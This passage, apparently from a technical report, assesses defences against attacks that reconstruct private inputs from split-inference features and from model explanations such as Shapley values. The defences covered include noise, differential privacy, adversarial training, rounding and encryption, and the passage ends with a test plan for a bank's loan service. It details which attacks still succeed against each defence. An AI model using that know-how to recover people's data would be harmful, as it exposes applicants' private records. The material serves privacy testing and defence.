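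Sending 5% of the features cut the number of bits by about 93%, but similarity fell only from 0.559 to 0.435. A similarity of 0.142 means the attacker has learned nothing about the particular image. The positions could also identify people. Hoefler and colleagues compared reconstructed faces with photographs of 211 people, and the best match was the right person 24.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The rate was still 20.8% when the inverse model had never seen any of those people in training.

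A company that adds noise to the feature values but sends their positions unchanged leaves most of the leak in place. Randomising the positions stops the leak, but the server can no longer use the features. If the company always sends the same positions, they carry no information about the image, but the values at those positions then reveal it.

The choice of attack mattered here too. A search that used the model's parameters scored only 0.059 on the positions, because it had trouble matching a list of yes-or-no entries. An inverse model trained on just 100 images scored 0.173. A tester might well have run only the search and approved the system, because knowing the parameters usually helps an attacker.

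### Dropping and shuffling pieces of an image

Leggio and colleagues studied split inference with vision transformers in September 2026. These models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The device can shuffle the tokens before sending them, or drop or merge some to save work.

Shuffling the tokens weakens an ordinary inverse model, but an attacker can largely undo this defence by restoring their order. The ordinary model's average similarity was 0.700 with the tokens in order and 0.246 after shuffling. However, a vision transformer adds a code for each patch's position at the start, and traces of that code remain through many layers. Leggio and colleagues trained a network to predict each token's original position, put the tokens back in order and then reconstructed the image almost as well as without shuffling.

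Retraining the ordinary inverse model on shuffled tokens would probably not have exposed the problem, because that model is built for lists in which each position corresponds to a fixed part of the image. A tester may therefore have to redesign the attack as well as retrain it.

Dropping tokens permanently removes information, so it protects more. In one setting, the device dropped 40 random tokens after each of the first four blocks of layers and sent only 37 of the original 197. The attacker then used another network to fill in the missing tokens from the remaining ones. When token dropping or merging was set for the best balance of accuracy and privacy, reconstructions got substantially worse only at the later splits of the model trained to classify. For the model trained to fill in missing parts, similarity stayed above 0.5 at every depth.

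Leggio and colleagues then removed the position codes and retrained the device's layers, one block at a time, to keep the server's answers close to the originals. They combined this with shuffling and retrained every part of their attack on the new features. For the model trained to classify, similarity was between 0.36 and 0.39 at the four depths they tabulated, and accuracy was between 78% and 81%. When they also trained the device's layers to defeat a simulated position predictor, similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.29, but accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

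### Adding noise

Adding a random number to each feature is easy, but it can make the top model less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested five strengths of noise against their attacks on vertical federated learning. On the Credit data, the attacker who had similar records and could make queries recovered 98.1% of input features under the strongest noise and 98.2% without noise.

One likely reason is that the company sent far more intermediate features than it had columns of data, so an inverse model can average out much of the noise. If 25 features each gave an estimate of a customer's income with an independent error of about £10,000, the average of those estimates would have an error of about £2,000.

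On the Bank data, the same attack's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 18.96% with the strongest noise. Exactly 18.96% appears six times in the Bank results, for different attacks, defences and strengths, and it is lower than the 21.0% for random guessing. Those inverse models had therefore probably stopped learning and were giving the same answer for everyone. A real attacker would notice this failure and try other training settings. At half that noise strength, the attack's accuracy was 98.5%.

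On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the strongest noise setting also reduced the model's accuracy from 74.9% to 65.0%. The similarity of the reconstructions to the originals fell only from 0.85 to 0.75.

Yang and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that changing one protected record alters the probability of any output only by a bounded factor. On Credit, the attack still recovered 96.8% at the strongest privacy setting. This kind of training limits what the model reveals about its training records, but the company still computes each customer's intermediate features directly from that customer's data.

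Applying the guarantee to the features themselves would require the features of any two inputs to be nearly indistinguishable, as Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) explain in *InfoDecom*. The server could then hardly score a good borrower differently from a bad one.

Two defences designed for federated learning, PA-iMFL and VFLDefender, also failed on Credit, where the attack that uses similar records and queries recovered more than 98% against each. On CIFAR-10, VFLDefender cut that attack's similarity from 0.85 to 0.23, but an attacker who trained a substitute for the victim's layers instead of using queries still reached 0.87. The model's accuracy fell to 67.0%.

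#### Calculating how much noise to add

Some methods calculate the noise from a chosen limit on the leak. Deng and colleagues describe one by Maeng and colleagues, which sets the standard deviation of the noise to:

σ = √( S / (d · L) )

Here d is the number of input features and L is the chosen limit. S measures how strongly the released features respond to the inputs. To calculate it, the company squares the change in each released feature per unit change in each input, then adds up the squares. The attacker's average squared error should then be at least 1/L.

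For example, suppose a company releases three times a customer's scaled income and sets L to 25. Then S is 9, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(9/25) = 0.6. The attacker divides the released number by three, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean squared error of 0.04, or 1/25.

The guarantee covers only attackers whose estimates are right on average whatever the true value is. If it covered every attacker, setting L to 1 would guarantee an average squared error of at least 1, but someone who always guesses 0.5 for a feature between 0 and 1 never has a squared error above 0.25. An inverse model whose estimates lean towards typical customers' values can have an error below the limit in the same way.

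### Training against a simulated attacker

A company can train its layers to hide what an attacker would use, instead of adding the same noise to everything. It trains an inverse model alongside them as a simulated attacker, and adjusts the layers so that predictions stay accurate while the attacker's reconstructions get worse.

In *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with others on CIFAR-10. The device ran the first two layers of an image classifier, about 10% of the computation. The researchers gave their attacker full access to each defended model and its training data. All the defences in the table include the bottleneck, a narrow layer that limits how much the device sends.

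| Defence | How it works | Model's accuracy | Attacker's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.9% | 0.0014 |
| Bottleneck only | Sends 8 channels of features | 90.9% | 0.0041 |
| DistCorr | Penalises statistical dependence between inputs and features | 89.5% | 0.0082 |
| Dropout | Discards some features | 87.8% | 0.0104 |
| Noise_Nopeek | Adds noise | 87.2% | 0.0159 |
| ResSFL | Simulated attacker | 89.7% | 0.0240 |
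| PATROL | Simulated attacker, with more but thinner layers | 89.6% | 0.0293 |
| Noise_ARL | Simulated attacker and noise | 87.8% | 0.0336 |

PATROL was more accurate than Noise_Nopeek and nearly doubled the attacker's error, to 0.0293, but it did not stop the leak. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a plain grey image would have an error of 0.083, so the attacker still learned a lot.

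PATROL reduced accuracy more when the model's task was to recognise faces, from 86.7% to 79.2%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the facial details a model needs for this task are closely tied to the person's identity. A credit model may have a similar problem with income, since hiding income from the agency could also make it unavailable to the model that assesses the loan.

A simulated attacker can be weaker than a real one, so Xia and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to every attacker:

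mean squared error ≥ e^(2H/d) / (2πe)

Here d is again the number of input features, and H is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the input remains once someone has seen the intermediate features. Calculating H for real photographs is impractical because H depends on how varied all possible photographs are. A company therefore can't use the formula to promise customers a particular minimum error.

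The formula can still guide training. Xia and colleagues add a little noise and train the device's layers to give similar features to inputs with the same answer, so that the noise hides the remaining differences. Adding this method to the defences in the table raised the attacker's squared error on new images by 13% on average, and by 40% for faces, with almost no change in accuracy. Since these errors are squared, the typical pixel error rose by only about 6% and 18%.

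Defences can also fail against newer attacks. Qiu and colleagues tested their attack on three defences that change how the device's layers are trained or which features they send. At the first split, the attack reached 33.1 decibels without a defence, 31.2 against DISCO, 29.1 against Siamese Defense and 22.4 against NoPeek, which uses the same kind of penalty as DistCorr. Only NoPeek made much difference, but Lei and colleagues reconstructed images from deep layers of models protected by NoPeek and DISCO.

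### Removing information the task does not need

Deng and colleagues argue that noise costs so much accuracy because most of it goes to hiding details that the model never needed. Their defence, InfoDecom, published in November 2025, removes such details before adding noise:

1. The device divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, from its average brightness to its finest texture, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the 10 strongest, which carry most of what people see, and keeps 54.
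2. Training adds a penalty that pulls the features of different images closer together, while still rewarding correct answers.
3. The device adds noise, using a formula to meet a chosen limit on the leak.

InfoDecom was tested on a ResNet-18 with only the first layer on the device, where defences are usually less effective because little of the image has been discarded. On CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 73.3% and a reconstruction error of 0.084. Without the first step, the device had to add more noise to meet the same limit, and accuracy fell to 62.7% with almost the same error. This supports the argument that removing details first reduces the accuracy lost to noise. InfoDecom also had a better balance of accuracy and error than the four other defences tested.

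However, 73.3% is low for CIFAR-10, where Xia and colleagues' undefended classifier, a different network, scored 91.9%. Deleting more of the image quickly lowers accuracy, to 69.1% with 41 numbers per block and 36.5% with 32.

An error of 0.084 also doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction is unrecognisable. Deng and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so making every pixel brighter by 0.29, about 15% of the range, would produce the same error but leave the picture easy to recognise. InfoDecom mostly deletes information about overall brightness and broad shapes, so an attacker could get those wrong and still recover revealing outlines. A tester should check whether people or software can recognise the reconstructions. In Deng and colleagues' examples, InfoDecom did hide the images better than the other defences at similar accuracy.

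On a set of faces, the attack's error was 1.10 when 32 numbers per block were kept. That is worse than guessing 0 for every pixel, which gives an error of at most 1, so the result doesn't show how much a better attack would recover.

On a server with powerful graphics processors, InfoDecom took 6.64 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.26 for the undefended layer. A phone would probably take longer. InfoDecom's first step works only on images, but a lender could apply the same idea to a table by leaving out columns that barely improve the model's predictions. An attacker could then only guess the values in those columns from the remaining ones.

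### Encryption and secure computation

The strongest protection is to let the server compute on features it cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Secure multi-party computation splits each number among several servers. For example, a company could split a feature of 7 into 52 and −45 and send one part to each of two servers. If it chooses the split at random, neither server can recover the feature unless they combine their parts, but they can still run the model together.

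Both methods have strong mathematical guarantees, but they require much more computation and communication. According to *How Breakable Is Privacy*, split inference rarely uses such encryption because devices have limited resources and users need quick answers. The paper also mentions side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. A less demanding option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read.

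Like an encrypted connection, these protections don't help once the recipient is entitled to read the features. For example, a protected processor might run only the first layers and send the features to ordinary hardware, where the server's operator can read them. Dong and colleagues give the example of an outside auditor who inspects a language model's intermediate features for signs of errors or misuse. The auditor has to read the features to do the job, and could store them and reconstruct users' prompts later.

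Hiding the features does not stop attacks that use only the model's final scores, such as the equation-solving attack described earlier. A company that adopts secure computation should therefore also check who receives the scores and whether they know the model's parameters.

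## Reducing what explanations reveal

A customer has to be able to read her explanation, so a bank can't encrypt it the way it can encrypt intermediate features. The bank can instead make the explanation coarser, shorter or noisier, or limit who receives it. Luo and colleagues tested several such changes against their own attacks, using a neural network on Google Cloud and 1,600 queries.

### Rounding the contributions

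Luo and colleagues rounded each feature's contributions to one of 5, 10 or 20 values. This made the attack without data less accurate, and the attack produced an estimate less often. The rounding had little effect on the inverse network, which learns from similar records.

They explain the difference by counting possible reports. With k levels and n features, there are kⁿ possible reports. A credit record with 23 features and only five levels has 5²³, or about 12 quadrillion. The attacker has at most 1,600 records, so two of them are unlikely to share a report, and the network can still tell the records apart.

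The count overstates the variety, because contributions cluster and tend to rise and fall together. Distinct reports also don't guarantee accurate reconstructions. But five levels are still quite informative. Suppose a feature's values are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and its contribution rises linearly with the value. Each level then covers a fifth of the range, and an attacker who guesses the middle of the correct fifth is off by 0.05 on average. Without rounding, the inverse network's average error was 0.09 on the Adult data and 0.06 on the Bank data, so rounding may mostly have removed detail that the network wasn't using.

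After rounding, feature values that are further apart share the same contribution, so the attack without data finds matching records over a wider range. A tester who ran only this attack would wrongly conclude that rounding works.

If the bank gives each feature its own five levels, a feature that barely affects the score can reveal as much as an important one. Using the same step size for every feature avoids this. For example, if a feature's contributions all lie between −0.02 and 0.02, rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns them all into 0. The drawback of any rounding, as Luo and colleagues point out, is that customers with different records may receive the same explanation.

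### Releasing fewer contributions

Luo and colleagues also released contributions for only the most important features, and had the inverse network reconstruct just those features. They measured a feature's importance by how much its contributions vary across customers. They argue that picking the largest contributions in each report would be less useful, because an important feature can have a small contribution for a particular person.

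| Share of contributions released | Average error, Adult | Average error, Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.091 | 0.064 |

Releasing a fifth of the contributions limited the attacker to a fifth of the features, but the attacker recovered those slightly more accurately. These are the features the model relies on most, which in a loan model would probably include income and debts.

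The limit also assumes that the attacker can't work out the contributions the bank withholds. In the earlier two-feature example, the contributions sum to the score of 4, so an attacker who sees the score and the first contribution, 1.5, can calculate the second, 2.5. If the bank withholds several contributions, the attacker learns only their sum, but could still guess some of the missing inputs from the ones already reconstructed. Luo and colleagues did not measure how accurate such guesses would be.

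The bank should list the same features in every customer's letter. If each letter instead showed that customer's largest contributions, the choice of features would also reveal information, much as the positions of the largest intermediate features did in Hoefler and colleagues' tests.

### Dropout during training

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that a network can't depend too heavily on any of them. It is a common defence against attacks that exploit memorised training records. When Luo and colleagues switched off 20%, 50% or 80% of the neurons in each hidden layer, their attacks generally became more accurate.

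The reconstruction attacks don't depend on memorisation, and work best when Shapley values change steadily with the inputs. Dropout reduces overfitting by smoothing the model, which makes the Shapley values change more steadily and makes the inputs easier to reconstruct from them.

At 80%, the network learned its task poorly and kept some of its initial randomness. The attack without data estimated fewer features, but the inverse network did about as well as before. A bank would therefore gain little from degrading its loan model this much.

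### What differential privacy can protect

Differential privacy compares two versions of the data, D and D′, that differ in one protected record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection and usually needs more noise. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. The formula doesn't specify whose record is protected, and for explanations there are at least three possibilities.

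| Protected record | Where the noise goes | Who may remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A training record | Training of the bank's model | The loan applicant |
| A record used to build the explanation | Calculation of the explanation | The loan applicant |
| The explained record | The explanation report | People in the training data |

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Patel and colleagues argue that if the bank trained its model with differential privacy and computes explanations from that model alone, the explanations can't weaken the privacy guarantee for the training records. If the explanation software also reads private records, for instance to choose reference values, those records need separate protection.

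Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. Adding noise after training can be worse. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) added noise to the output values inside a fraud detector's decision trees, and the detector's score on a balanced test fell from 0.90 to 0.50, about what guessing would achieve.

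As with intermediate features, even perfect protection of the training records would leave the loan applicant exposed.

### Adding noise to one person's explanation

Luo and colleagues argue, without testing it, that differential privacy can't usefully protect the explained record because it would require every applicant to receive nearly the same explanation.

The argument is sound for a strong guarantee, but the meaning of "nearly" depends on ε. Suppose a report must show whether income raised or lowered the score, and be correct 95% of the time in both cases. With δ set to zero, ε must be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Anyone who steals the report learns that fact with the same reliability, so noise can't hide it from a thief while still revealing it to the customer.

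Averages over many applicants are much easier to protect than single reports. Suppose the bank limits each of 23 contributions to between −0.5 and 0.5, sets ε to 1 and uses Laplace noise, a standard choice. The noise must be scaled to the largest total change that one person's record could cause. This change is 23 for a single report and 0.023 for an average over 1,000 people.

| What the bank releases | Standard deviation of the noise on each contribution |
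|---|---|
| One applicant's contributions | 32.5 |
| Averages over 1,000 applicants | 0.033 |
| Averages over 10,000 applicants | 0.0033 |

The noise would hide an income contribution of −0.21 on a single report, but not an average of −0.21 over 1,000 applicants. The contractor in the loan example checks for bias by comparing groups, so it may need only averages. The calculation assumes that each applicant belongs to one fixed group and that the bank publishes the averages once. Publishing a second set from the same records would double ε.

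In their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues take a more favourable view of noise. They describe differential privacy as mathematically rigorous and say it needs little computation. They also say it makes Shapley values hard to exploit because the values for different inputs become indistinguishable. They cite Luo and colleagues' paper in support, but that paper gives the same property as the reason differential privacy won't work.

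Part of the disagreement arises because Lin and colleagues cover several uses of Shapley values. Shapley values can also measure how much each training record is worth, and several of the defences they cite protect records in that setting. They do warn that noise, rounding and partial release can easily change the size or ranking of Shapley values, and that few studies measure this effect. Their open-source software, SVBench, includes all three defences, so a tester can compare them on the same model.

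#### A test on fraud detection

Gul and Homayounvala simulated three banks that trained a fraud detector together. They limited the norm of each vector of 40 SHAP values to 0.8, then added Laplace noise directly to the values, with ε set to 1.2. An attacker then used the values to guess whether a transaction had been in the training data.

| Model | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained centrally, without noise | 61.67% |
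| Trained by three banks, without noise | 51.58% |
| Trained by three banks, with noise | 49.75% |

Most of the improvement came before Gul and Homayounvala added any noise. They tested the attack on 1,200 explanations, half of them from training records, so an attacker who guessed at random would usually score between about 47% and 53%. Without noise, the attack on the jointly trained model already scored in that range, so the experiment can't show that the noise helped. They say they did not test an attacker who retrains on the noisy explanations, and they did not try to reconstruct any transactions.

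They report that eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. This is probably true of averages over many transactions, but not of individual explanations. If the noise had a scale of 0.8/1.2, as their description suggests, the noise added to each SHAP value had a standard deviation of 0.94. The vector of 40 true values had a length of at most 0.8, so a single explanation would be mostly noise.

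Even this much noise would give the explained transaction a weaker guarantee than ε = 1.2. The absolute differences between two lists of 40 values, each with a Euclidean length of 0.8, can add up to about 10. Dividing by the scale of the noise gives an ε of about 15, which allows one transaction to be millions of times as likely as another to produce a given explanation.

#### Noise without a guarantee

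A bank can also add a moderate amount of noise and measure how much harder an attack becomes. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Allana and Dara did this for explanations that assign each feature a contribution, measuring attribute inference alongside the quality of the explanations and predictions. Of the 12 defences that Oksuz and colleagues tabulate, only this one was tested directly against an attacker inferring part of an explained record. The defence doesn't protect raw gradients, or explanations that an attacker derives from the model's scores.

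If the bank adds fresh noise to each copy of a report, an attacker who gets several copies can also average the noise out. The bank should therefore draw the noise once per report and reuse it in every copy.

### Reconstruction from differentially private explanations

Patel and colleagues designed DPGD-Explain, a method that protects the records used to build an explanation. Like LIME, it explains a decision with the coefficients of a linear model. It fits this model to a separate set of m records and adds noise at every step.

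The guarantee limits how much the explanation can depend on any one of those m records, but it doesn't limit what the explanation reveals about the applicant. In *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, Toma and Kikuchi therefore followed Luo and colleagues' approach and trained a network to reconstruct the explained records.

On the Adult data, every level of noise reduced the share of features the attack got right, but the attack still beat random guessing. Its success rose and fell irregularly as ε changed, so stronger noise did not always improve protection.

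Toma and Kikuchi also tested film reviews, representing each one by whether it contained each of 500 common words. The attack network got more of these 500 entries right with the noise than without it. They suspected that it had learned very little from the noisy explanations and was predicting "absent" nearly every time, which is usually correct because a review contains few of the 500 words.

The AUC, which this habit doesn't inflate, fell from 0.72 without noise to 0.57 with ε set to 10, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. The noise had weakened the attack, even though the share of correct answers had gone up.

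The noise also damaged the explanations. One negative review called a film "awful" and among the "worst" the writer had seen. The explanation without noise correctly gave both words a negative effect, but the one with ε at 10 did not. Across the tests, explanations with ε at 10 were not much closer to the noiseless ones than those with ε at 0.01.

The method protects the explained record only as a side effect, and a bank could easily lose that protection. For a given ε and number of steps, the method adds noise in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of records the bank uses to build its explanations. If the bank used ten times as many records, it would add a tenth of the noise. Its formal guarantee would stay the same, but an attacker would receive a much less noisy explanation of the applicant's record.

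### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, looked for cheaper defences that don't require retraining the model. For five explanation methods, including DeepLIFT and basic saliency maps, they changed the finished explanation in three steps:

1. Clip very large values to a fixed limit.
2. Mask weak values by setting them to zero.
3. Add random noise to the result.

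They instead adjusted the settings of SHAP, LIME and eight other methods. For SHAP, they changed the number and shape of the segments it divides an image into. Their SHAP results therefore don't show the effect of clipping or masking, and the segment changes can't be applied to a loan record, which has no image segments.

They report that these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. They measured leakage as the share of training images that an attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For photographs of road signs, leakage fell from 37.6% to 0.2% with DeepLIFT and from 28.8% to 0.3% with SHAP. Training the model with differential privacy left leakage at 8.2% with SHAP.

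The 3.3% figure is less reassuring than it looks because Ben Hmida and colleagues judged usefulness by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score. Adding noise alone to the saliency maps of road signs made them score as 88% more stable, and so more useful, even though noise doesn't help anyone understand a decision.

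Their search chooses settings that defeat a particular attack model, so a tester should train a new attack model on the altered explanations. They tested only membership inference on images and did not try to reconstruct the inputs.

A linear model illustrates what someone could still reconstruct of a loan application after clipping and masking. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 2 and a reference value of 0.5, so its contribution is 2 × (x − 0.5). The bank clips contributions at −0.5 and 0.5, and masks those between −0.2 and 0.2 by setting them to zero.

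| True value of x | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | It is at most 0.25 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.4 | The exact value |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | It is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.75 | The exact value |
| 0.75 or more | It is at least 0.75 |

Clipping and masking hide the exact value for 70% of the range, but even there the attacker can narrow the value to a quarter of the range or less. Adding noise would blur the values the attacker can still recover exactly, but it would also make the explanation less accurate.

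Other defences have been tested only against different threats, so their results don't show whether they would protect a loan applicant's record. Oksuz and colleagues report that differentially private counterfactuals made it harder to copy a model. Small changes to explanations, chosen to mislead an attack that copies image classifiers, altered that attack's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Researchers tested another defence, XRand, against attackers who use explanations to plant hidden faults in a model.

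### Spreading the contributions more evenly

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, trained a model so that a few features would not dominate its explanations. The model forecast household electricity use, and a large contribution from the kettle at a certain hour could reveal someone's routine.

Their method converts the sizes of a record's SHAP values into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, then calculates their entropy:

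H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Entropy is higher when the shares are more even. Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, while four equal shares have the highest possible entropy, 1.39. Training penalizes the model when the entropy moves away from a chosen target.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on three British houses. In one, entropy rose from 5.34 to 6.22 and the average forecasting error rose by about 12%. In another, the forecasts became more accurate. Most of their privacy measures improved. However, a larger difference between explanations of training and test records means more privacy, and in the third house this difference fell slightly, from 0.432 to 0.417.

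They use the word "attacks" for statistics of this kind, such as the similarity between two explanations. They do not report how often an attacker would correctly identify a training record, and they did not test reconstruction.

Evening out the contributions could make reconstruction easier. In the earlier linear example, rounding contributions to two decimal places shifted an attacker's estimate by up to 0.25 for a feature with a weight of 0.02. If training raised that weight to 1, the shift would be at most 0.005, and the attacker could accurately recover a feature that rounding had largely hidden.

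### Access, retention and query limits

Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data because attackers may obtain a report second-hand. The bank should check who is asking for a report, give staff access only to the reports they need, encrypt reports in storage and in transit, keep access logs, and delete reports after a set time. These controls reduce the chance that someone gets a copy, but they don't reduce what a stolen copy reveals.

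A bank may not need to store the contributions. If it keeps the application, the model version and the reference sample, it can recalculate them when a customer complains. With sampled Shapley values, it would also need to record which feature orders it used. Not storing the contributions would keep them out of backups and monitoring systems, where access controls may be weaker than those on the applications.

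Query limits offer less protection. Ten people or false identities, each making ten test applications, would be enough for Luo and colleagues' attacks. Oksuz and colleagues warn that attacks that need few queries can look like ordinary use.

Removing the contributions from the public form would do more, because an attacker could no longer collect pairs of inputs and contributions there. But each letter that prints both contains such a pair. Someone who collected 24 sufficiently varied letters could train the linear attack against a model with 23 features without querying the bank.

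### Giving reasons in words

The bank could replace the numbers with short reasons, such as "your debts are high compared with your income". If it chooses three reasons from a fixed list of 23 and prints them in alphabetical order, there are 1,771 possible combinations, so the explanation carries at most 10.8 bits of information. A report with 23 contributions rounded to five levels could carry up to 53 bits.

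This comparison limits the total amount of information but doesn't show how sensitive that information is. "You missed a payment in the past year" reveals a private fact outright. "Your income is below £25,000" reveals more than "your income is low for this loan". Luo and colleagues did not test verbal reasons, so the bank can't assume from their results that an attack would fail.

Reasons also have to explain the decision, and three vague sentences may not meet the CJEU's standard. The bank could also state how much a different income would have changed the result, but that figure would need testing too.

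### A choice for the loan service

For the loan service described earlier, the bank could release the following.

| Recipient | What the bank releases | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, after logging in | Her inputs, the decision and three reasons in words | Numerical contributions |
| Anyone using the online form | A provisional yes or no | Scores and contributions |
| The contractor | Noisy average contributions for fixed groups of at least 1,000 applicants | Individual contributions and scores |
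| The phone retailer | Whether the customer qualifies for the contract | The score |
| The public | A written description of how the model works | The simplified model |

The bank leaves the contributions out of the applicant's letter so that attackers can't use them for training. If she challenges the decision, an authorised employee can calculate the contributions and go through them with her.

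The contractor may need to examine individual cases, such as applicants with very unusual scores. It can do that on the bank's own computers, with logged access and no way to export the data. The bank can stop offering the simplified model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

This leaves the reasons as the main thing to test. A customer might forward them to a debt adviser without her inputs, or they might appear in a call-centre log. The tester should therefore retrain Luo and colleagues' inverse network on the decision and reasons exactly as the bank would release them:

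1. Take 1,600 past applications and generate the decision and reasons for each.
2. Turn each possible reason into a yes-or-no column, and train the network to reconstruct all 23 inputs.
3. Train another network on the decision alone, using the same applications and the same amount of tuning.
4. Compare the two on 380 other applicants, checking each sensitive input separately.
5. Repeat the training with only 100 applications, to represent an attacker who knows less.

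Suppose the decision alone lets the attacker estimate income to within £2,000 for 57 of the 380 applicants, or 15%. If adding the reasons raises the number to 65, the difference could easily be chance, but a rise to 133 would mean the reasons reveal income. In that case, the bank could replace "your income is low for this loan" with "the loan is large for your circumstances", and retrain the network on the new wording.

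If the bank decides after all to send the contractor individual contributions rounded to five levels, the tester should train the same network on the rounded values. The attack without data would be a poor substitute, because rounding weakens it much more than it weakens the network. For a linear model, the tester should also try the linear attack.
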